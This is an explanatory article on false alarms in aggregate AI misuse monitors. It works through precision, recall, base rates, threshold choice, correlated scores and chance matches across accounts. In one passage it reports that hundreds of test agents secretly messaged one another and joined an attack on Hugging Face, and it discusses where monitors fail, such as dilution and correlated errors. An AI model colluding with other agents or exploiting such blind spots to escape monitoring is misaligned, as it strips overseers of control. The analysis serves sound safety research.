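# Over-detection in aggregate safety monitors: false alarms, precision and recall

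## What is an aggregate monitor, and what counts as over-detection?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public mostly monitor their use one conversation at a time, but some harm isn't visible in a single conversation. For example, a software developer might ask an AI agent (a model that can operate a computer as well as write replies) to open a website and click a button, to test whether the button works. A fraudster might make the same request to run a "click farm", which produces thousands of worthless clicks that an advertiser pays for. The two conversations can match word for word, and only the surrounding pattern of use distinguishes them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) uses this example to explain why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted a new kind of monitor when it first let Claude operate computers in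 October 2024.

The older kind of monitor, a per-transcript monitor, judges each conversation on its own. It is usually a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and scores it for harmfulness. An operator can add up the flags on each user's conversations to get a violation rate, but this does little against a click farm, because each click scores close to zero and the violation rate stays near zero even after ten thousand clicks. An aggregate monitor judges many conversations or accounts together, looking for harm that no single one reveals. It may read everything one customer did in a week, or compare the traffic of thousands of customers.

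A monitor that looks for click farms can mistake harmless activity for one. For example, a large retailer testing its website before a sale also produces thousands of near-identical clicks, perhaps from dozens of accounts. Over-detection means flagging more harmless activity than the monitor's purpose can justify. Any monitor that catches much will sometimes be wrong, and how much error is acceptable depends on its purpose, so no single error rate marks where over-detection begins. An analyst who opens ten flagged files a day and closes nine of them may think the tenth is worth the trouble. But a company that automatically banned ten customers a day, nine of them innocent, would have a scandal.

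### How an aggregate monitor works

Designs differ, but most go through the same stages in the same order.

1. Score each conversation. A cheap per-transcript monitor gives it a number for suspiciousness, or a language model writes a short summary of it.
2. Group the conversations that seem to belong together. They may come from one account, or they may look alike. To measure likeness, a program turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then collects neighbours into a cluster.
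3. Judge the group. A language model reads the summaries or the most suspicious excerpts side by side and decides whether they add up to a campaign, meaning a set of conversations or accounts that serve one harmful aim.
4. Act on the judgement. The system sends the group to a human reviewer, or it blocks a request without waiting for one.

Anthropic's summarization system mostly groups by user and leaves warnings and bans to people. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a "stateful" monitor, meaning it keeps a memory of earlier conversations. This monitor groups by similarity across accounts and allows or refuses each request as it arrives. In both designs, a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, determines which cases get attention. An alarm here is any flagged case, whether or not it turns out to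 be harmful.

### Two cases of distributed harm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the individual tasks that Claude received "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues describe the discovery as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". Anthropic is less specific, saying that the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection, so it is unclear how much of the evidence was connected by software and how much by analysts.

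The other case had no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed such activity by one agent in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5.

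This second case is weaker support for aggregate monitors than it looks. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but it was not running them on these tests. By OpenAI's account, the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This retrospective result may overstate how well the monitors would have done at the time, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve a monitor's recall for this sort of behaviour. Still, reading a single agent's reasoning might have been enough to raise the first alarm, although establishing that the activity involved 1,200 agents required reading many transcripts together.

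### Right alarms and wrong ones

A yes-or-no detector can produce two kinds of correct result and two kinds of error. In an invented example, 1,000 accounts use an AI agent to click through websites, 50 of them belong to click farms, and the monitor flags 59.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click-farm accounts | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless accounts | 19 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 950 |
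| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (40 of 59, or 68%). Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm (19 of 950, or 2%).

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the table that share is 19 of 59, or 32%, sixteen times the false positive rate, which divides the same 19 accounts by all harmless accounts instead of all alarms. The gap grows as harmful cases become rarer, so a monitor can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision. Innocent customers care about the false positive rate because it is their chance of being flagged, while the analyst with 59 files to read cares about precision.

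### The unit of count

The table counts accounts. It could have counted messages, conversations, clusters or campaigns, and every figure taken from it would have changed.

In the same example, the 40 click-farm accounts that the monitor caught all belong to one farm, and the 10 it missed belong to another. The 19 harmless accounts it flagged belong to a single software-testing firm. The monitor had sorted the 1,000 accounts into 40 clusters: one for each farm and 38 harmless ones, including one for the testing firm. Each of the testing firm's accounts held 500 conversations, and every other account held 100.

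| Unit | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 4,000 of 13,500 (30%) | 4,000 of 5,000 (80%) | 9,500 of 102,600 (9%) |
| Account | 40 of 59 (68%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Cluster | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 38 (3%) |

The monitor made the same decisions in every row, but the middle row makes it look best. The sensible unit to count depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer opens one file per cluster, the cluster is the natural unit for measuring the reviewer's workload, and if the company bans accounts, it should count accounts.

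Published results often mix units, sometimes for good reasons. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a per-transcript monitor that catches 93.1% of harmful chunks and flags 5.44% of harmless traces. A chunk is a passage that holds one request, action or explanation, and a trace is a whole session. The monitor flags a trace as soon as any chunk in it crosses the threshold. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold by traces because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

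The same monitor can have a low false-alarm rate per chunk and a high one per session. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless chunk in 400, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless session of n chunks is 1 − (1 − 1/400)ⁿ. This is about 5% for 20 chunks and 39% for 200. Longer sessions give a monitor more chances to be wrong, though the true increase is usually slower than this because real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions.

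The false positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless traffic. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of the rate in the main test, even though some of those sessions were extremely long. They had calibrated the monitor on harmless traces that they call challenging. Readers need both the unit and the population to interpret a false positive rate.

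Aggregate monitors make the mixing worse because they look for whole campaigns but interrupt individual requests. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and they count false positives as the share of harmless conversations in which it refuses something. Each choice is defensible, but a campaign of a hundred harmful requests gives the monitor a hundred chances to catch it. Because one figure counts campaigns and the other counts conversations, they don't belong in one table of outcomes, and calculating precision requires first converting both to a common unit.

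### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms are coincidences. Among millions of users, a few dozen unconnected people will click the same button in the same minute, or ask about the same obscure software on the same afternoon. A monitor that compares every user with every other is bound to find such groups. Judging whether a group is coordinated means estimating how many similar groups would appear if nobody were coordinating.

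In other cases the likeness is real and has an innocent cause. The testing firm's 19 accounts behave alike because one employer told them what to do. Students with the same assignment send similar questions, and so do strangers who copied a popular prompt from the same web page. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), an account of how three rival AI companies harvested Claude's answers to train their own models, includes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt "may seem benign on its own", but the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Similarity and volume alone don't show that accounts are coordinated, since a popular template from an online course could also arrive thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also based its attributions on network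 addresses and request metadata, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. More conversations of the same sort would not have shown whether the accounts were coordinated, because they would only have added evidence that the accounts were alike.

The last source is the judging model. Even when the grouping is sound, the language model can reach the wrong verdict by misreading a conversation or by supplying a sinister explanation where an ordinary one would do. Sumers and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff checked Claude's summaries of computer-use sessions against the originals and rated 96% of them accurate enough for deciding about harm. At that rate, a model that reads 200 summaries at once would be relying on about eight that fall short. METR faced a similar difficulty when its investigators had so many transcripts that they had to delegate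 much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

### Alarms and refusals

Over-detection is different from a chatbot's refusal of a harmless request. A refusal is the model's own response to the request, and the user sees it at once and can rephrase or go elsewhere. An alarm comes from a separate system, and the user may never hear of it. One wrong judgement about a cluster can also affect every account in it. Sumers and colleagues distinguish refusals from alarms, noting that Claude regularly refuses tasks that break Anthropic's rules and that the monitor is meant to catch both attempted and successful misuse. A refusal and an alarm can therefore both be correct responses to the same conversation.

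Over-detection is harder to distinguish from false refusal when a monitor can block requests. If Brown and colleagues' monitor blocks a request, the user sees a refusal, just as if the chatbot had declined it. Alfano and colleagues ran their monitor on 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from a test for false refusals, and it flagged 5.73% of them at the setting described above. For measurement, it matters which system made the decision, because retraining the chatbot will not fix a monitor.

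The consequences of a false alarm also differ. Since the July incident, OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so a false alarm at that level can halt a research run.

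## Why can an accurate monitor still raise mostly false alarms?

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. In the click-farm example, one account in twenty belonged to a click farm, and the monitor had a precision of 68%. On a real service the base rate is probably much lower, and precision falls as the base rate falls, even if the monitor works as well as before.

### Bayes' theorem applied to alarms

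Call the base rate π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Some alarms are right: the conversation is harmful and the monitor catches it, which happens in a fraction rπ of all conversations. Other alarms are false: the conversation is harmless and the monitor flags it anyway, which happens in a fraction f(1 − π). Dividing the first fraction by the sum of the two gives precision:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

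This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm. It works for accounts and clusters as well as conversations, as long as r, f and π all use the same unit.

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
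| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of this monitor's 10,089 alarms are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, even though most people would call it accurate. There are 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Psychologists call overlooking this imbalance the base-rate fallacy.

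Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision would rise only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, there must be as many false alarms as true ones, so f(1 − π) = rπ. The false-positive rate f would then be 90/999,900, or about 0.009%. To reach it, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of 111 without losing any recall.

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before an alarm, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by r/f, which is 90 here, giving 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. Statisticians call r/f the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong an alarm is as evidence, whatever the base rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses this form to explain why a tiny false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct. The rate has to be small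 compared with the base rate, and 1% is a hundred times larger than 1 in 10,000.

Published tests of AI monitors tend to use much higher base rates of harm. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, calculates precision for a test set in which 8.1% of cases are harmful, which it treats as a realistic rate. A language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate reaches 60% precision. A monitor that matches fixed patterns has 86% recall but also flags 78% of harmless cases. Its likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an alarm raises the probability of harm only from 8.1% to 8.9%. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 10,000, the language-model judge would have a precision of about 0.2%.

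*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell from the innocent-looking early steps of a plan that the plan will end in something unethical. It uses a base rate of 8%, taken from studies of malicious queries to chatbots, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. None of the models combined a precision of at least 70% with a miss rate of at most 25%. Gemma3-27B, an open model, missed 14% of the unethical plans, but only 35% of its alarms were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, for a precision of 100%, but missed 31% of the unethical plans. Because the benchmark has only 1,000 plans, that result doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 3 in 1,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, such a false positive rate would reduce precision to about 2%.

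The formula also applies to Alfano and colleagues' monitor. Its 93.1% recall is per passage, but its 5.44% false positive rate is per session, so applying the formula requires assuming that the monitor also catches 93.1% of harmful sessions. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. With the 0.56% false positive rate on ordinary coding sessions, the figure would be 1.6%. The assumption about recall matters little, because even perfect recall would barely change either figure.

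### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson brought this argument to computer security. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson argued that such a system is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to recognise attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a longer article, also compared the false alarm rate such a system needs with the results of real detectors.

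Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. If ten records count as one event, the installation produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. One security officer, who also has other duties, handles the alarms.

With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets about one false alarm a day. If the system also catches both intrusions, 66% of alarms are right. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% are right. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%. Axelsson wrote that at that point no one would care when the alarm went off.

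Axelsson's argument depends on psychology as well as arithmetic, and the evidence for the psychology is thinner. Nobody had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. The arithmetic depends on the guess of two intrusions a day, and Axelsson described the probabilities as subjective.

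Several of the real detectors in the comparison had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the requirement allowed, so only between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been correct. A few came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson had doubts about the largest evaluation, which Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA. Detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A detector with too narrow a model of normal traffic would have passed that test and then raised false alarms as soon as users did something new.

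### What moving the threshold can do

An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise the threshold. To see the effect, suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful conversations follow normal distributions (bell curves) with means of 0 and 2, respectively. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. The table shows the expected number of alarms in a million conversations.

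| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 22,748 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 15.9 | 1,350 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3 | 32 | 6.7% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes more than 99% of the false alarms, but it also removes 95% of the true ones. Precision rises thirtyfold but is still below 7%, and the monitor now misses nearly everything it was built to detect.

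Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem. The scores rank the conversations, and the threshold only sets how far down the ranking the monitor raises alarms. Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, so it cannot improve recall. To improve both precision and recall, the monitor has to rank fewer harmless conversations above harmful ones. If the harmful scores had a mean of 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 4 would catch half the harmful conversations with the same 32 false alarms, and precision would be 61%. To catch 90% of them with half the alarms correct, the mean would have to be about 5.

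The monitor would probably raise more false alarms on real traffic than the bell curves predict. At a threshold of 4, false alarms come only from the rare harmless conversations that score very high, and real traffic likely contains more of those than a normal distribution would.

Better separation can come from a better model. Alfano and colleagues compared their monitor, which reads the internal activity of the AI model, with a second language model that read the text. At settings meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, their monitor had a recall of 93.1% and the second model had a recall of 72.7%. Better separation can also come from more evidence, which is the statistical case for aggregate monitors. If every conversation in an account is of the same kind and the scores are independent, adding up n scores multiplies the separation by the square root of n. Seven conversations would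 then raise a separation of 2 standard deviations to 5.3. But real scores from one account are far from independent, because if a software tester's first conversation looks like click fraud, the next six will too.

A satellite service shows both kinds of change in practice. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches radar images for a type of ocean wave and sends its detections to experts to check. Its precision was 79.4% on a test set with equal numbers of images with and without waves, but 19.2% in operation, where roughly one image in twenty shows a wave. The 19.2% was probably still too high, because the experts had mostly reviewed the images that were more likely to show a wave.

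Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193. Precision rose to 46.4% and recall fell from 96.3% to 81.8%, which Pinelo and colleagues call "a redistribution of errors along a fixed curve". They improved the results more by training on a wider variety of wave-free images and changing the model. With recall kept at 80% or higher, the new version reached 92.7% precision on a sealed test set where 5% of images showed a wave. In service, it had 79% precision and 67% recall. They attribute the remaining gap to poorer separation of the live images rather than to a misplaced threshold, and they caution that the base rate is still only an estimate.

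### ROC and precision-recall curves

Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates, so researchers often plot them all on one curve. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and random guessing gives a diagonal line. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and random guessing gives a flat line at the base rate.

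A monitor can have a high ROC area and still raise mostly false alarms, because the area covers every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. The bell-curve monitor with harmful scores around 2 has a ROC area of 0.92, which many readers would consider excellent, but its precision was 0.2% when it caught half the harmful conversations. In the million-conversation example, it needed a false positive rate below 0.009% for half its alarms to be right. That range is less than a ten-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so nearly all of the area comes from thresholds that nobody could use.

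Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. At one point on a ROC curve, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positive cases. When the data included 1,000 negative cases, it raised 160 false alarms, for a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negative cases, it raised 1,600 false alarms and precision fell to about 25%, but the ROC curve did not change. They then tested five existing programs that search for a type of gene, using data with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. A different program had the highest precision-recall area, 0.106, but a ROC area of only 0.772.

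Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, dispute the conclusion many researchers drew from results like these, that precision-recall curves are better when positives are rare. They argue that a ROC curve is supposed to stay the same when the base rate changes, because it describes the classifier, while a precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one particular data set. In their simulation, precision at the same point on a ROC curve falls from 87% with nine negatives for each positive to 39% with 99. For people who care mostly about the top scores, they suggest measuring only the ROC area below a low false positive rate, such as 10%. That helps, but when harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, a 10% limit is still about a thousand times too high.

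McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, raise a different objection, about the areas under the curves rather than the curves themselves. They show that fixing any ranking mistake improves the ROC area by the same amount, while the precision-recall area improves more when the mistake is among the highest scores, so the choice between the areas should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend the precision-recall area where false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not at issue, and the ROC area where misses are a serious problem. They add the fairness condition because the precision-recall area can favor improvements for groups with a high base rate at the expense of everyone else.

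All three groups agree on the arithmetic, and Richardson and colleagues note that one can calculate precision from any point on a ROC curve once the base rate is known. The argument over areas therefore matters less to an operator, who runs a monitor at one threshold on one stream of traffic and needs to know its precision and recall there. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which reports areas for monitors of AI agents, cautions against taking them as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic. Another reason it gives is that the monitors flagged many users whose harmful request the AI was about to decline anyway.

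### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a monitor gets right. In the million-conversation example it is 99.0%. A monitor that never raises an alarm would get the 999,900 harmless conversations right and score 99.99%.

F1 avoids this problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a monitor that catches nothing scores zero. But F1 changes with the base rate because precision does. Suppose a developer must choose between the monitor from the example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and a stricter one with 50% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate.

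| | 90% recall, 1% false positives | 50% recall, 0.01% false positives | No alarms at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, half of cases harmful | 94.5% | 75.0% | 50% |
| F1, half of cases harmful | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Precision, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.9% | 33% | none |
| Accuracy, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 99.0% | 99.985% | 99.99% |
| F1, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 |

On a balanced test set, the monitor with 90% recall has a clearly higher F1 than the strict monitor. On traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the strict monitor's F1 is more than twenty times higher. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show that the order of two classifiers ranked by area under the precision-recall curve can also reverse when the base rate changes. They warn that a researcher could pick the base rate that makes a favoured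 method look best.

Their remedy is to measure recall and the false positive rate on whatever test set measures them well, then calculate precision for the base rate of the real traffic. Brabec and colleagues advise against resampling the test set to match real traffic, because doing so can introduce large errors. The calculation assumes that the harmful and harmless cases in the test resemble the real ones, which was not true for Pinelo and colleagues' service. Correcting the scores themselves for a new base rate does not change the order of the cases, so the trade-off between precision and recall stays the same.

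### When low precision is acceptable

The main reply to the base-rate argument is that low precision does little harm if checking an alarm takes little effort. At a precision of 0.9%, a reviewer has to read 112 flagged conversations, on average, to find a harmful one. If the reviewer picked conversations at random, it would take 10,000, because only 0.01% of all conversations are harmful.

Whether 112 alarms per harmful conversation found is too many depends on whether a person or a language model checks them. At five minutes per alarm, a person would spend more than nine hours for each harmful conversation found, and about 840 hours on the whole batch. If a language model could check each alarm for one cent, the batch would cost about $100.

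A second automated check can also raise precision before a person reviews the alarms. Alfano and colleagues note that developers often run a fast monitor first, then a more accurate language-model classifier on what it flags. Suppose the second check also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the fast monitor's. Of the 10,089 alarms, 81 true and 100 false ones would remain, raising precision from 0.9% to 45%. In practice the errors will overlap, since if one model misclassifies a security student's homework as an attack, another probably will too. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and precision would be only 4%.

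Axelsson's point about attention answers the reply, at least where people do the checking. A reviewer who has just closed 111 false alarms may not read the next file carefully, however little time it takes. A language model does not get bored, so when one does the checking, only the reliability of its checks matters. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals, as a middle way between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them, which makes the detector pointless.

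How much precision a monitor needs also depends on how much harm a miss would do. Pinelo and colleagues' service accepted many false alarms at first, because it had few confirmed examples and every new wave was useful for training. Once it had thousands, expert time was the scarce resource, so precision became the priority. Missing some waves is acceptable because the satellite passes over the same places every 12 days, but an AI company that misses an espionage campaign may not get another chance to detect it.

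Even when flags are easy to check, checking protects users only if it happens before a flag has consequences. If the monitor in the million-conversation example immediately blocked every conversation it flagged, it would interrupt 9,999 harmless ones before anyone looked at them.

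## How does pooling evidence across many accounts produce patterns by chance?

Pooling separates harmful accounts more clearly from harmless ones. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmful conversations scored 2 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, and pooling four independent scores per account doubles that separation. The monitor adds up an account's four scores and divides the sum by 2, the square root of 4, so that the result for harmless accounts still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful accounts, the mean is 8/2, or 4.

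At a threshold of 4, the monitor still flags only about 32 in a million harmless accounts, but recall rises from 2.3% to 50%. If one account in 10,000 is harmful, precision rises from 6.7% to 61%. These figures, like the clusters and rules that follow, are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

The gain depends on two assumptions. The first is that every conversation in a harmful account is harmful. If only one in four is, the mean of the rescaled sum falls from 4 to 1, and the monitor catches about 0.1% of such accounts, which is worse than judging each conversation separately. Designers can avoid this dilution by adding up only the highest scores, but that creates another problem. The second assumption is that the scores of harmless conversations are independent, and violations of it are harder to notice.

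### When harmless scores rise together

Scores for harmless activity in one account are correlated when something other than harm affects them all, such as a technical term that the classifier misreads every time a security student uses it.

If the correlation between any two of the four scores is 0.5, the variance of their sum (the square of its standard deviation) is 10 instead of 4, because each score contributes 1 and each of the six pairs contributes 2 × 0.5. After rescaling, the standard deviation is √2.5, or 1.58. A threshold of 4 is then 2.53 standard deviations above the mean for harmless accounts, and about 0.57% of them cross it, about 180 times the planned 0.003%. A million accounts produce about 5,700 false alarms instead of 32, and precision falls to 0.9%. Recall is still 50%, so a developer who tested the monitor only on harmful accounts would not see the problem.

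If each pair of n scores has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the rescaled sum is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so a small correlation has a larger effect in a larger pool. The table shows the false positive rate at the same threshold of 4.

| Correlation between harmless scores | 4 conversations | 50 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 11% |
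| 0.5 | 0.57% | 21% |

A correlation of 0.05 would be easy to overlook in a sample of accounts, but it triples the false positive rate when a monitor pools four conversations. With 50 conversations, it multiplies the rate by about 500.

An operator who knew the true spread of the sums could raise the threshold. With four scores and a correlation of 0.5, a threshold of 6.3 brings the false positive rate back to 0.003%. If the harmful scores are correlated to the same degree, recall drops to 7%. That is still three times the recall from a single conversation, but much less than the 50% that pooling would give if the scores were independent.

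The Kish effective sample size, a formula from survey statistics, measures this loss by converting n scores with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent scores, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Four scores with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones. However many scores the monitor adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even with unlimited conversations correlated this way, the separation could not exceed 2.8 standard deviations, less than the 4 from four independent conversations.

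Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to language models that act as judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

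Other tasks show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which reviews this line of work, notes that averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share, and that the error cannot be detected from their scores.

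None of these tests involved misuse, so the correlation between judges of suspicious conversations could be higher or lower than 0.39. But the tests suggest that several models asked to confirm a cluster won't give independent opinions. When a monitor uses one model to score 50 similar conversations, the scores are probably even less independent, since the same model is reading the same kind of text each time.

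### Many comparisons

A monitor that looks for coordination has to compare accounts, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). If two unconnected accounts have a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling each other in some striking way, about 50,000 pairs will match by chance.

This kind of estimate needs a null model, a description of what the data would look like if nobody were coordinating. The p-value is the probability, under that model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Each of the 50,000 pairs has a p-value of 0.001, which most scientists would consider strong evidence in an experiment that tested one pair, but chance alone would produce 50,000 such pairs here.

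In *Mining of Massive Datasets*, Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman (2014) describe a rule of thumb they call Bonferroni's principle, which is to calculate how many matches random data would contain before searching the real data. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost everything the search finds will be false. In their example, a government looks for plotters by searching hotel records for pairs of people who were both at the same hotel on two different days. They assume a billion people, each of whom spends one night in 100 at one of 100,000 hotels, and 1,000 days of records.

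The chance that two given people are both at a hotel on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they are both at the same hotel that day is 1 in a billion. The chance that they share a hotel on both of two given days is 1 in 10¹⁸. There are 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 500,000 pairs of days, so multiplying the three numbers gives 250,000 suspicious pairs even if nobody is plotting. If ten pairs really were plotting, the police would have to investigate 25,000 innocent pairs for each real one.

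Collecting more data makes this worse. Doubling the records to 2,000 days quadruples the number of pairs of days, which raises the number of innocent pairs of people to a million. A stricter definition of suspicion greatly reduces the false alarms. If the search required the same hotel on three days instead of two, random travel over 1,000 days would produce only 0.08 pairs on average, but the police would miss any plotters who met only twice. The estimate also assumes that people choose hotels at random, and airline crews, who often stay together, would be enough to make it wrong.

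The same problem arose in forensic science when two different people in an Arizona database of 65,493 DNA profiles matched at nine of the 13 places on the genome that the test examined. The estimated chance of such a match was 1 in 754 million for any one pair. Weir (2007), in *The rarity of DNA profiles*, pointed out that the database contains more than two billion pairs, so the chance of finding at least one match that rare was about 94%. This estimate is rough because profiles are not independent. Relatives share DNA, and so, to a lesser degree, do all members of a population. With a cautious allowance for shared ancestry, Weir calculated that the database should contain 163 pairs that match that closely.

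The number of matches to expect by chance depends on how many comparisons the search makes. Had the investigators compared a single profile with the rest of the database, the chance of a coincidental match would have been about 1 in 11,500, so finding one would have been meaningful. Similarly, suppose each comparison a monitor makes between two accounts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a coincidental match. An analyst who looks for accounts like one confirmed click-farm account makes about 10,000 comparisons and should expect ten coincidences. An analyst who looks for any two accounts that are alike makes about 50 million comparisons and should expect 50,000.

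Rules about clusters have the same weakness. Suppose a monitor flags a cluster of 50 conversations if at least five of them score above a threshold that only 2% of harmless conversations exceed. A harmless cluster contains one such conversation on average, but some contain five or more by chance. If the scores are independent, the probability of this is 0.32% under the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in repeated trials. The rule would therefore flag about 32 of 10,000 harmless clusters. If the traffic also contains one real campaign and the rule catches it, only about one alarm in 33 is correct.

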